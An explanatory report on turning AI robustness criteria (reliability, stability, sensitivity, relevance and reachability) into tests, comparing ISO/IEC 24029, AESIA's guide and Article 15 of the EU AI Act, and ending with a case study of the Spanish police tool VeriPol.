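# Turning robustness criteria into tests for AI systems: reliability, stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability

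## What a robustness criterion is

Robustness is the ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance when conditions vary. A robust system performs about as well as usual when a photograph is darker than normal, a microphone picks up traffic, or a clerk mistypes a name. This aim is too vague to test, so a robustness criterion turns it into a rule that a system can pass or fail. Spain's supervisory agency for AI, AESIA (2025), uses five criteria (reliability, stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability) that share a small set of concepts.

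An image classifier is a program that receives a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), a joint standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), gives an example of a requirement for such a program. If the classifier correctly labels a photograph "car", it should still return "car" when the photograph is rotated by up to 5 degrees.

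That requirement is a *property*, a statement about behaviour that is either true or false of the classifier. To test it, a tester might make 100 rotated copies, spread evenly between 5 degrees left and 5 degrees right, and count how many no longer get the original label. The share that change is the *metric*, here the flip rate. If two copies come back as "truck", the flip rate is 2%. Someone must then decide the highest acceptable flip rate, which is the *threshold*. The classifier passes at a threshold of 5% and fails at 1%, and the property as ISO/IEC words it allows no flips. The *criterion* is the whole rule that the system passes if its flip rate over these rotations stays within the threshold.

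The threshold has to be set before the test. ISO/IEC's draft companion standard, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), requires this. A tester who sees a result of 2% and then sets a limit of 3% has only described the classifier, not tested whether it is robust.

Whether a system counts as robust can also depend on the metric. *Lost in Translation* (2024) measures robustness to one-pixel image shifts in two ways. It defines "consistency" as the chance that a random shift leaves the output unchanged, and "adversarial robustness" as whether the output stays the same under even the most damaging shift. If, for each image, exactly one of four possible shifts changes a classifier's label, its consistency is 75% and its adversarial robustness is zero. Consistency is the more useful measure when shifts are random, as with a jittering camera, and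 adversarial robustness is more useful when an opponent picks the shift or a single failure is unacceptable.

### The domain and the intended purpose

A *perturbation* is a specified change to an input or to the operating conditions, such as rotation, noise, a typing error or a missing record. A rule about rotating photographs must also specify which photographs it covers. ISO/IEC calls the set of inputs that the system should handle the *domain*, which developers describe through attributes with stated limits.

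Its example is a system that captures faces. A face should measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, and detection typically requires more than 70% of it to be visible. The system works best with the camera level with the face, and its performance drops when the view is more than 30 degrees above straight on or 20 degrees below. These limits determine which failures count, so missing a face 25 pixels wide does not count against the system. The tester can also use them to create perturbations by varying an attribute across its range. For example, she can start from a face seen straight on and produce the same face from 10, 20 and 30 degrees above. Attributes can also be non-numeric, such as the words in a sentence. Although the number of possible texts is infinite, a maximum sentence length still limits the domain.

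In the face example, half-profile faces lie inside the domain, but the system detects them less accurately, so a single threshold for the whole domain would be too strict in some parts or too lax in others. The 2025 ISO/IEC draft therefore requires testers to judge each part of the domain against its own threshold.

The 5-degree limit for the car classifier depends on the system's *intended purpose*. A camera bolted to a motorway gantry may never tilt by more than one degree, a hand-held phone often tilts by five, and a drone sees cars from every angle. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends for the system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider is, broadly, the body that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act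 also defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. Robustness is the maintenance of performance, so it has no meaning until someone states the purpose. AESIA likewise calls robustness inseparable from the domain of application, and so from the intended purpose.

ISO/IEC's earlier technical report, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), gives an example of a goal that is too vague to test, which is that a network should be robust to inputs unlike those in its training data. The same network can fully meet this goal or completely fail it, depending on which inputs the tester picks. The report's improved version requires the inputs to come from the same domain and names the metrics, but it still needs a threshold before a tester can say that a network has failed.

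### Inside and outside the domain

Once the domain is defined, a tester can test unusual conditions within it or conditions outside it. The 2025 ISO/IEC draft illustrates the difference with a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. *In-domain* robustness covers distant background speech, hiss from a cheap microphone or a corrupted audio file. It also covers technical terms borrowed from English, which are part of the language but sound unlike most of it.

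Austrian German, with its own words and pronunciation, lies outside the system's domain, so how the system behaves on it is a question of *out-of-domain* robustness. Testing this doesn't commit the provider to supporting Austrian speakers, but it lets users know what to expect if they use the system on those speakers anyway, as some will. Where such use is foreseeable, the AI Act calls it "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and AESIA asks providers to include it when they analyse robustness.

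The draft also counts a less obvious case as out-of-domain, where each input is of the expected kind but the mix has changed. Suppose the provider designs the recogniser for equal numbers of male and female speakers, and a customer uses it where 80% are men. If it gets 96% of words right for women and 90% for men (invented figures), its overall score falls from 93% to 91.2%, though the system hasn't changed. The draft doesn't keep the two categories entirely separate, since it also discusses shifts in the distribution of data under its heading for in-domain assessment.

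### Local and global robustness

The car property concerns one photograph. ISO/IEC calls such a property *local* because it describes behaviour around a sample input. A proof of the property would cover every rotation of this car up to 5 degrees, but it would not extend to other cars. A *global* property covers every input in the domain.

Global properties are harder to write down. When each input has its own meaning, such as a speed or a distance, an engineer can list the valid range for each and demand good behaviour throughout. The engineer can't do this for images, because nobody can say in terms of pixel ranges which ones are photographs of cars. A colour image of only 40 by 40 pixels contains 4,800 values with 256 possible levels each, so the number of possible images has more than 11,500 digits, and nearly all of those images look like static.

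AESIA wants both kinds for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. It advises spreading local tests as widely as possible over the domain, so that weak points and weak border areas show up while developers can still fix them. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it doesn't provide a global guarantee, however many inputs the tester tries.

### Performance and robustness

A score on ordinary test data measures performance in typical conditions, but not how that performance would change if the conditions did. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave four image-reasoning models illustrated physics questions, then made each picture slightly brighter or darker, 15 times. On the original pictures, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored similarly, at 93.2% and 91.8%. Under the altered exposure, GPT-5.5's flip rate was 9.6% and Claude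 Opus 4.8's was 21.7%.

GPT-5.5's flip rate of 9.6% corresponds to 41 flips, which implies roughly 430 questions, so a question apparently counts as flipped if any of its 15 altered pictures changes the answer. That makes the rate closer to a worst case than to an average, and a single random change in exposure would probably flip fewer answers. Accuracy is still a clue to the flip rate, since flips became rarer across the four models as accuracy rose. The least accurate, Gemma-3-12B, got 47.8% right and had a flip rate of 62.4%. But four models are a small sample, and the two most accurate show that the link can be weak.

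The rotated car also illustrates a real problem. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) found that small rotations and shifts alone could significantly lower the accuracy of image classifiers. Jung and colleagues rotated medical images by 1.5 to 4 degrees. At least one such rotation changed Qwen3-VL-8B's answer for 110 of 192 images and Gemma-3-12B's for 126 of 200. Both models are small, so the figures may not hold for the strongest ones.

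An ordinary score can also hide a model's failures when it repeats a task. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) introduces a benchmark of elementary tasks that measures whether a model solves a task consistently across repeated runs and close variants of the question, whereas other tests accept one success in several attempts.

Flip rates compare a system with itself and ignore the right answer, so a classifier that answers "car" to every picture has a flip rate of zero. A change in brightness can also correct a wrong answer, and if corrections balance new errors, accuracy stays the same while individual answers change. The 2021 ISO/IEC report warns that a stable system can lack robustness and a robust system can be unstable, though it still regards stability as a strong indicator of robustness. In the exposure test, most flips did harm, and the two smaller models were right on only about 30% of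 the flipped inputs.

The 2025 ISO/IEC draft describes two ways to set the pass mark. A tester can run the same performance test under expected and unexpected conditions and limit how far performance may drop, which the draft describes as especially useful outside the domain. Or she can build a test for one perturbation and limit the share of cases that fail, which suits questions inside the domain. If her test only compares the output before and after the change, she doesn't need to know the correct answers.

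### Three kinds of evidence

A hundred rotated copies are only a sample of the possible angles, and the angles between them remain untested. How much this matters depends on the kind of evidence. The 2021 ISO/IEC report distinguishes statistical, formal and empirical methods.

*Statistical tests* apply a metric to a set of data and produce a figure with some level of confidence. If a tester draws 300 rotations at random and the label never changes, she can be about 95% confident that the true flip rate is below 1%, because a classifier that flips 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials only about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.049). This result applies to rotations drawn in the same way, and a rare angle could still change the label. Statistical methods can cover a wide range of inputs and find failures, but they cannot guarantee that none exist.

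*Formal proofs* treat the network as a mathematical function and check whether any angle in the range changes the label. According to ISO/IEC, the result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer. Unlike sampling, a proof covers every angle in the range, including those nobody tried. It applies only to the stated set, so a proof for 5 degrees does not cover 6 degrees or mud on the lens. Large networks are difficult for these methods and usually require approximations. AESIA points out that the perturbation must also be written as a function with a limited parameter, which is the angle for rotation but is not obvious for "bad weather".

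*Empirical trials* put the system into a realistic setting and rely on observation and expert judgement. A field trial of the car classifier would use real cameras on a real road and could expose problems no one had thought to list, such as glare from wet tarmac at dusk. The results apply to the scenarios that came up, and another team might not be able to reproduce them because they depend partly on judgement. ISO/IEC treats all three methods as partial indicators, each suited to a different aspect of robustness, and expects evaluators to combine them.

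### Verification and validation

*Verification* confirms, through objective evidence, that a system meets its specified requirements. *Validation* confirms that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. For the car classifier, verification checks whether the label stays the same at tilts up to the specified 5 degrees, and validation checks whether that limit is high enough for use on the road. If the camera brackets sag and the real tilt reaches 8 degrees, the classifier can pass verification but fail validation because the specification set the limit too low.

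Those are the definitions in the 2021 ISO/IEC report. AESIA starts from the same wording but treats verification more narrowly, as a first step that doesn't require running the program on real data, followed by validation, which involves running the verified system on real datasets. A test on real photographs could therefore count as verification for ISO/IEC and as validation for AESIA.

The European Commission's definitions page describes "validation data" as data for evaluating a trained system and tuning its settings during development. A separate category, "testing data", is for the independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. A high score on validation data doesn't validate a system in the engineering sense, because the developers have already adjusted the system to do well on it.

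## The standards and the law behind the five criteria

AESIA took four of its five criteria from an international standard about neural networks, which are programs that learn numerical settings from data instead of following hand-written rules. AESIA added the fifth, reliability. The EU's AI Act, which the guide explains to companies, names none of the five. The standards, the guide and the law use several of the same words in different senses, and a tester who confuses these senses can write the wrong rule.

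### Where the five criteria come from

ISO/IEC's publications on the subject form the 24029 series. Part 1 is the 2021 technical report, Part 2 is the 2023 standard with the rotated car, and Part 3 is the draft of December 2025. The four criteria come from Part 2, which covers formal methods of proof. Because a proof needs an exact statement, ISO/IEC split robustness into questions that can be stated mathematically: whether the output stays the same (stability), how far it moves (sensitivity), which inputs move it most (relevance), and where a series of outputs can lead (reachability). ISO/IEC adds that the list isn't exhaustive and that new robustness properties may appear.

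The 2022 ISO/IEC draft had a clause each on stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability, but its list of definitions included only stability and sensitivity. The published version also defines relevance, as the ordered relative importance of an input's impact on the output, and reachability, as whether an AI agent can reach a set of states in a given environment.

Part 3 applies the four criteria to statistical tests, and some of their meanings change. Stability is a matter of degree in Part 2, the "extent" to which the output remains the same, but Part 3 defines it as the ability to produce an unchanged output under specified perturbations. Relevance changes more, from a ranking of inputs to a judgement about whether an output is acceptable, given the inputs that influenced it. ISO/IEC warns that this judgement is subjective and hard to generalise from one input to the next. Reachability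 becomes a variation on stability or sensitivity in which the network acts in a loop, so the tester feeds it connected sequences instead of independent inputs.

AESIA extended the criteria from neural networks to AI systems in general. It points out that stability also applies to rule systems, decision trees and statistical learning methods. This seems right, because the definition of stability doesn't depend on how the program computes its output. For example, a hand-written rule that approves a loan at an income of €30,000 and refuses it at €29,999 is unstable at that boundary.

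AESIA's rewording of the definitions is less helpful. It defines both stability and sensitivity by how much the output is *allowed* to change, which confuses the metric (how much the output does change) with the threshold (how much it may change). It also makes the two definitions almost identical.

In practice, the choice between stability and sensitivity depends on the type of task. A classifier returns a label, which either changes or doesn't, so stability is the natural criterion. A regression program returns a number, such as a temperature or a dose, and almost any change in the input will move that number a little. Sensitivity is more useful here because it measures how far the number moves. AESIA assigns the two criteria to tasks along these lines, although it uses "sensitivity" in its worked example of a text classifier.

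The table uses the definitions that best fit the rest of the set. The rotated car example comes from ISO/IEC and the insulin pump example from AESIA, while the other three are illustrations. AESIA doesn't tie reliability to any kind of task.

| Criterion | Definition | Tasks it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system shows consistent intended behaviour and results, over repeated runs and over time in use. | Any task that the system performs repeatedly | A triage program gives the same patient record the same correct urgency score on Monday and on Friday. |
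| Stability | The output stays the same when the input changes within a stated domain. | Classification, identification, automated decisions | A photograph labelled "car" keeps that label when it tilts by up to 5 degrees. |
| Sensitivity | The output varies by no more than a stated amount when the input changes. | Regression, interpolation, control of a quantity | An insulin pump keeps every dose within the manufacturer's limits as glucose readings vary. |
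| Relevance | The inputs that ought to matter carry the most weight in the output. | Tasks that a person could also do and check | A loan program refuses an applicant because of debts and income, not because of a typeface on the form. |
| Reachability | A system acting step by step can, or cannot, arrive at a given set of states. | Agents and control systems that act in a loop | A warehouse robot can get to the loading bay and can never enter the walkway for staff. |

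### "Achievability" and reachability

The English version of AESIA's guide uses both "reachability" and "achievability" for the same criterion, which can make it look as if there is a sixth. "Reachability" appears in the opening list, while the passages on verification and monitoring have "achievability" in the same position, after stability, sensitivity and relevance. Both passages cite ISO/IEC 24029-2, where the fourth property is reachability. The Spanish version, AESIA (2025), has *alcanzabilidad* in all three places. The verb *alcanzar* can mean "to reach" or "to achieve", and the translator apparently used the first meaning in the list and the second in the later passages.

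The slip could mislead a tester who relies on the English word alone. "Achievability" suggests success, such as the robot getting to the loading bay, so the tester might check only whether the system can reach its goals. Reachability also covers failure states that the system must avoid, such as the robot entering the staff walkway.

The two later passages also leave out reliability. This fits the history, since they repeat ISO/IEC's four criteria and not AESIA's five.

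### Three meanings of reliability

AESIA defines reliability as the consistency between the first estimates of a value and later ones or, in statistics, as the overall consistency of a measure. By that definition, bathroom scales that show two kilograms too much every morning are reliable, even though they are inaccurate.

ISO/IEC 22989, the standard for general AI vocabulary, defines reliability more strictly, as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results" (quoted in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, 2025). The scales do not meet this definition, because nobody intended the extra two kilograms. Neither does a triage program that gives a patient with chest pain the lowest urgency score ten times out of ten, although it would count as reliable under AESIA's wording. AESIA's definition is closer to *repeatability*, the precision of repeated measurements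 over a short period with the same operator, place and equipment. The European Defence Agency lists repeatability as a separate property.

ISO/IEC 25059 raises a different problem. Its quality model for AI systems divides broad qualities into narrower ones, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes robustness as one part of reliability in that model. AESIA cites ISO/IEC 25059 for the same point, but it also lists reliability as one of five properties that express robustness, which reverses the relationship.

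This could matter in a contract. Suppose a hospital orders a "reliable" triage program, and the supplier shows that it gives the same correct answer to the same record ten times running. On AESIA's list, the supplier has dealt with reliability and still has four criteria to go. Under ISO/IEC 25059, the supplier hasn't finished with reliability, because that also includes coping with typing errors and missing fields. The European Defence Agency follows the broader reading when it turns to metrics. To evaluate reliability, it recommends measuring:

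- performance on data similar to the training data
- performance on data that differs somewhat from it
- the ability to recognise data that differs greatly from it
- the quality of the system's confidence estimates
- robustness to inputs that an attacker has altered.

An error in AESIA's glossary makes the link to ISO/IEC 25059 harder to follow. The standard belongs to the SQuaRE family, short for "Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation", but the glossary defines SQuaRE as a semi-quantitative risk assessment. The guide's bibliography has the correct name. The standard's model may also change. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists ISO/IEC 25059 as under development even though a 2023 edition exists, so a revision is apparently under way.

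The ISO/IEC 22989 wording is the most useful of the three for testing because it requires results to be both consistent and as intended. If a tester applies it only to repeated runs and to time in use, it also does not overlap with stability and sensitivity, which concern changes to the input.

### A reversed note on sensitivity

ISO/IEC 24029-2 almost certainly contains a mistake. It defines sensitivity as the extent to which a network's output varies when its inputs change, so a more sensitive network changes its output more. But the note below the definition describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative".

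In the 2022 draft, ISO/IEC correctly described sensitivity as "responding to change when input change is informative", and stability as not responding when the change is noise. According to both notes in the published version, a more stable or more sensitive network is "less likely" to change its output. That is correct for stability, but the note on sensitivity should read "more likely". An editor probably rewrote the two notes together and used the same phrase in both.

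A jump in an insulin pump's glucose reading from 6 to 14 millimoles per litre is informative, and a good pump responds with more insulin. A fluctuation between 6.0 and 6.1 may only be sensor noise, and the dose should hardly change. On a literal reading of the published note, a pump that ignored the jump would be more sensitive than one that responded to it. Testers should therefore use the definition and the draft's version of the note.

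Even with the note corrected, it is unclear whether high sensitivity is good. In the 2022 note, high sensitivity is a virtue because the network responds to real information, while AESIA wants to limit it because the pump must not exceed the recommended dose. A pump needs both a minimum and a maximum response. Some tests must also specify which way the output should move. In one example from ISO/IEC's 2025 draft, a program judges whether a text is positive or negative. The tester adds a positive phrase at the end and checks that the program's confidence in "positive" rises, or at least doesn't fall by more than a set amount.

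Sensitivity also has an unrelated meaning in medicine and statistics, where it measures performance rather than robustness. It is the share of real positives that a test finds, also called recall, so a cancer detector with a sensitivity of 95% finds 95 of every 100 cancers. AESIA also uses this meaning in its annex, where it explains "balanced accuracy" as the average of sensitivity and specificity. A provider who reports "sensitivity: 95%" therefore needs to say which meaning they intend.

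### Performance metrics in a list of robustness metrics

The same annex has a section called "Metrics to Establish Robustness". Most of the entries are standard measures of performance, including these three:

- *F1* combines precision, the share of flagged items that are real positives, with recall.
- *AUC*, the area under the curve, is the chance that a program scores a random positive item above a random negative one.
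- The *Matthews correlation coefficient* runs from −1 to 1 and takes account of all four kinds of result: correct and incorrect positives, and correct and incorrect negatives.

Each of these metrics scores a program on one set of data under unchanged conditions, so none of them measures robustness by itself. AESIA makes its strongest claim about Hamming loss, the share of wrong labels when an item can carry several labels at once. Lower values show only that the program made fewer errors on the data the tester used, but AESIA writes that they "indicate greater robustness".

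Testers can use these metrics to measure robustness by comparing scores across conditions. In an invented example, a tester runs a spam filter on 200 emails, half of them spam. On clean text, the filter catches 90 of the 100 spam messages and wrongly flags 10 genuine ones, which gives an F1 of 0.90 and a Matthews coefficient of 0.80. The tester then adds typing errors to the spam, and the filter catches only 60 messages while still flagging the same 10 genuine ones. F1 falls to 0.71 and the Matthews coefficient to 0.52. The first two scores measure the filter's performance on clean text, and the drop in scores measures its robustness to typing errors.

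As with the one-pixel image shifts, the result can depend on the metric. If the largest acceptable drop is 0.20, the filter passes on F1, which drops by 0.19, but fails on the Matthews coefficient, which drops by 0.28. Both metrics are valid, so the tester has to choose both the metric and the threshold before the test.

Later in the annex, AESIA does describe tests that perturb inputs, and it tells providers to match the metrics to the system's goals. Its list also includes cross-validation, which comes closer to measuring robustness. In cross-validation, developers train and test a model several times on different splits of the same data and see how much the score varies. ISO/IEC also includes this method in its 2025 draft, but says it gives only a rough estimate of how well performance will hold up.

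### What Article 15 requires

The AI Act deals with robustness in Article 15, which covers high-risk systems. AESIA's guide reproduces the text. Its first four paragraphs have the following effect:

- **Paragraph 1** requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Systems must also perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle.
- **Paragraph 2** gives the European Commission the task of encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology authorities.
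- **Paragraph 3** requires the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it.
- **Paragraph 4** requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. It mentions people and other systems as a particular source of trouble. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backups and fail-safe plans.

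Paragraph 4 also covers systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Their providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A program that ranks employees for promotion could create such a feedback loop if it learned from past promotions, including some it had recommended.

The article does not define robustness or set a metric, a threshold or a list of criteria. Paragraph 3 requires a declaration of accuracy only, but Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions to include the level of robustness at which the provider tested the system. Neither article specifies how to express that level, so one provider could report a flip rate and another a fall in F1, and a buyer could not compare them.

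The two standards of effort don't quite match either. An "appropriate" level is good enough for the purpose, while "as resilient as possible" suggests that the provider should keep improving the system for as long as it can. Suppose a factory robot already copes with every fault its maker considers likely, and a second camera would help it cope with a few more. Paragraph 4 might require the maker to add the camera, even though paragraph 1 seems not to.

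AESIA fills some of these gaps in its guide. It asks providers to document the minimum acceptable value of each robustness metric. If a provider can't guarantee those values, the system needs a way to alert a human operator or, where necessary, to shut down. But the guide isn't binding, and AESIA presents it as practical advice until European standards arrive.

### How lawyers and engineers read the same words

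For ISO/IEC, robustness means maintaining performance, while the Act puts more emphasis on avoiding harm. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's aims, describe technical robustness as resilience to harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour. They suggest mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when something is wrong.

A delivery robot that stops in thick fog isn't robust to fog by the engineering definition, because its deliveries have fallen to zero. But by the Act's description, stopping may be exactly what a robust system should do. Conversely, a robot could complete 95% of its deliveries in both clear and foggy weather, but its failures might change from late parcels in clear weather to collisions in fog. Judged by its delivery rate, it would be robust to fog, even though fog made it more dangerous.

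ISO/IEC's 2025 draft accepts that a provider can achieve robustness through organisational measures, such as handing control to an operator. For a system that delivers parcels, the tester then checks whether it detects fog accurately enough to hand over in time. The metric is the share of foggy conditions the system detects, rather than the share of parcels it delivers.

The word "resilient" causes a smaller problem. The ISO/IEC 22989 definition, which the European Defence Agency reproduces, describes resilience as the ability to recover quickly after an incident, and the agency measures it by the average time to recovery. Paragraph 4 is at least as much about withstanding errors as about recovering from them. A program that crashes on every damaged file and restarts within two seconds would score well on the agency's measure, but it would be a poor example of resilience to errors.

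Article 15(5) of the Act treats inputs designed to fool a model as a cybersecurity matter, while the ISO/IEC standard counts resistance to such inputs as part of robustness. The same test results may therefore belong in a provider's cybersecurity file under the Act and in its robustness file under the standard.

The word "consistently" in paragraph 1 is harder to interpret. The paragraph requires consistency "in those respects", meaning accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The most natural reading is that a system must maintain its levels of all three over time. AESIA reads it this way, as a duty to keep systems from degrading once they are in operation. Engineers often use the word about individual outputs, to mean that the same input produces the same answer.

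A system can satisfy the first reading and fail the second. Suppose a program assesses 1,000 applications and gets 900 right. When the provider runs the same applications a month later, the program corrects 75 of its earlier mistakes and makes 75 new ones. Its accuracy is still 90%, but 150 applicants have received a different answer. Whether this breaches paragraph 1 may depend on whether "robustness" includes giving the same person the same answer twice. The Act leaves that open, so a careful provider would measure both overall accuracy and how often individual answers change.

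### The missing European standard

EU law often leaves technical detail of this kind to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a company follows one, authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity". A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of the official European standards bodies, is responsible for the AI Act's standards. The Commission's request has separate items for accuracy and robustness, according to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts to join the work.

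The committee first planned to cover both accuracy and robustness in one document, Part 2 of the AI trustworthiness framework series. The project started in May 2025, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* project page of DIN, the German standards body. In December 2025, AESIA wrote that this draft, prEN 18229-2, would be the foundational standard for assessing accuracy and robustness ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Comments on the draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute, ISS (2025).

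The committee then rearranged the series. By July 2026, Portail Qualité listed Part 1 as logging, Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight. No part covered accuracy or robustness. Both topics returned on 4 August 2026 as two new projects, which DIN lists as Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness.

AESIA's reference is therefore out of date, and a provider who looks up prEN 18229-2 today will find a draft about transparency. The change is easy to miss because DIN still lists the 2026 version of Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", although the summary there mentions only transparency. StandICT.eu lists the same document as "Transparency".

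Part 5, on robustness, is also behind the others. According to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, the logging draft went out for public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment, on 28 May 2026. The enquiry on human oversight ran until 7 October, according to DIN. By then, Part 5 had been a registered project for only two months.

ISO/IEC 24029-3 won't fill the gap soon. Work on it began in August 2023, the draft followed in December 2025, and the German edition of the draft is dated February 2026. Luxembourg's July 2026 list includes the 24029 series among published standards, but Parts 1 and 2 were already published, so the listing doesn't show that Part 3 has been. Testers can use the methods in Part 3, but its requirements may change. Publication alone wouldn't create a presumption of conformity, because that also requires a reference in the EU's Official Journal.

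Most of the Act's high-risk duties, including those in Article 15, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems with uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding on promotions at work, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

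That leaves 16 months between the start of the robustness project and the first deadline. ISO/IEC took more than two years from the start of Part 3 to produce its December 2025 draft. The European committee may be quicker because it can reuse what it wrote for the combined version, but it still has to complete a draft, a public enquiry and a final text. Providers of the first systems to come under Article 15 may well have to choose their own robustness criteria and thresholds, and be ready to defend them, before a harmonised standard exists.

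## Stability: software that flags false police reports

A stability criterion tests whether a system's output stays the same when its input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. AESIA illustrates this with a program that labels police reports as true or false. The provider concludes from its risk analysis that a stray detail or keyword must not decide the label. The worst error is to label a genuine report false, because the police may then not handle it properly. AESIA doesn't name a real system, but Spain's National Police used a program of this kind, called VeriPol, from 2018 to 2024.

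### How VeriPol worked

VeriPol read the text of a robbery report and estimated the probability that the complainant had made the robbery up. Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues trained it on 1,122 reports from 2015, 534 of them true and 588 false (*Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports*, 2018). An experienced officer spent two years labelling the reports and set aside many he or she could not classify with certainty. VeriPol therefore learned from the clearer cases, and its published accuracy applies only to those.

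The program turned each report into a list of weighted features, such as which words it contained, how often they occurred and how long the text was. "Lawyer" added 0.43 to a report's total and "day" added 0.48, while "bus" subtracted 0.52. The total was the logarithm of the odds that the report was false, so adding "lawyer" multiplied those odds by about 1.54. If a report had a 45% probability of being false without the word, adding it would raise that to about 56% (ignoring small effects on other features) and change the label from true to false at the standard cut-off of 50%.

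Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues measured VeriPol's accuracy by training it on all the reports except one, testing it on that one, and repeating this for every report. It was right 91.5% of the time, labelling 52 of the 534 true reports false and 43 of the 588 false reports true. Two police experts who judged 659 of the same reports were right 76% and 73% of the time, compared with 93% for VeriPol.

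The 91.5% may be somewhat too high. The settings in the paper correspond to a single list of 160 features, which suggests that the researchers chose the features once, using all 1,122 reports. If so, each report influenced the choice of words before it was used as the test case.

In June 2017, ten police departments in Murcia and Málaga tried VeriPol on new robbery reports and on all open robbery cases from that year. Officers questioned complainants whose reports VeriPol rated as having a high probability of being false, and about 84% of them confessed. The researchers treat this as a minimum for the share of correct flags, since some liars may not have confessed. That assumes no honest complainant confessed under pressure. The pilot also can't show how many false reports VeriPol missed, because officers followed up the reports it flagged. The number of cases closed is unclear too, because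 the paper's text gives 25 in Murcia and 39 in Málaga, but its table gives 31 and 49.

The police then introduced VeriPol across the country. It had processed about 84,000 complaints by 2020, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*, and a source at the interior ministry said that it flagged about one in 20. That is too few to fit the published error rates, because a program that wrongly flags nearly 10% of true reports and correctly flags most false ones must flag at least about 10% of all reports. The police may have raised the cut-off, but it seems more likely that the ministry was counting cases that ended with a finding of falsehood, which made up 4.7% of the complaints processed in 2019.

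### Criticism, withdrawal and a missing test

*Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, a University of València study coordinated by Martínez Garay (2025), compared three Spanish prediction tools and found VeriPol the least transparent. The researchers warn that VeriPol could work less well for people with weaker Spanish or an unfamiliar dialect, but they didn't have the data to check. Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025) lists more of their objections, including the small training sample and the lack of a protocol for using the tool.

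The police stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024. The interior ministry told Civio that the tool was not valid in judicial proceedings, while the University of Oxford (2025) says the decision came after regulatory changes in the EU. Neither account mentions stability.

Stability was a concern, though, because VeriPol analysed the police officer's wording rather than the complainant's. An officer told AlgorithmWatch that police write down what they have understood, in their own words. Two officers could therefore turn the same statement into two different texts, one with "lawyer" in it and one without. An obvious test would be to give both officers the same recorded statement and compare the labels VeriPol gives their reports. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues report no such test, nor any other in which they reworded a report to see whether its label changed.

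Another officer told AlgorithmWatch that a report might pass as true simply because it mentioned a "pocketknife". The word isn't among the weights in the 2018 paper, so the officer may have been mistaken or using a later version. A published flip rate would have helped settle the matter, but there isn't one.

### What the criterion has to specify

The stability property takes one line to write. Let *x* be a report, let *x′* be a changed version of it, and let *f* be the program that assigns the label. The property is then:

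For every *x′* within the permitted changes to *x*, *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*).

ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires a stability criterion to define at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected stability property. For a false-report classifier, the inputs could be Spanish robbery reports of up to 1,000 words, each with up to 5% of its words replaced. The outputs would be "true" and "false", and the property would be that replacing the words never changes the label.

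ISO/IEC also allows an open-ended version, in which the tester looks for the largest domain over which the output is stable. A tester could replace 1% of the words, then 2%, and so on until labels start to change. This is useful for comparing two classifiers that do the same task, provided the tester applies the same criterion to both over the same domain.

The criterion has to hold throughout the domain, not just for a set of examples. If a tester replaces 20 words of a 400-word report using a list of 10,000 words, there are about 10^113 possible results. Without a proof that covers every input, the tester can only test a sample and estimate how often the criterion fails.

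### AESIA's test, step by step

AESIA describes a sampling test for its example:

1. Select equal numbers of reports labelled true and false from the data set aside for verification.
2. Take a broad, general list of Spanish words.
3. Generate new versions of each report by randomly changing 5% of its words.
4. Compare the program's output on the new versions with its output on the originals.

The provider then extends the test to the validation stage. AESIA doesn't specify how many reports to use, how many versions of each, or the highest acceptable flip rate, so the provider has to set these before the procedure becomes a criterion.

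Checking whether a label stays the same is a test of stability, although AESIA calls it a test of sensitivity. It would be a test of sensitivity if the tester measured how much the probability behind the label changed. If the label changes at 50%, a report can go from 5% to 45% and keep its label, while a move from 49% to 51% changes it. If the program provides a probability, it makes sense to record both the probability and the label.

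A more serious problem is that random replacement can change what a report means. "He threatened me with a knife" might become "he threatened me with a sandwich", and a program that then flags the report as false may be right. ISO/IEC recommends stability criteria for domains where the expected answer is known to stay similar, and random replacement doesn't guarantee this similarity. Many of the altered reports will also be nonsense that no officer would write, so they fall outside the domain.

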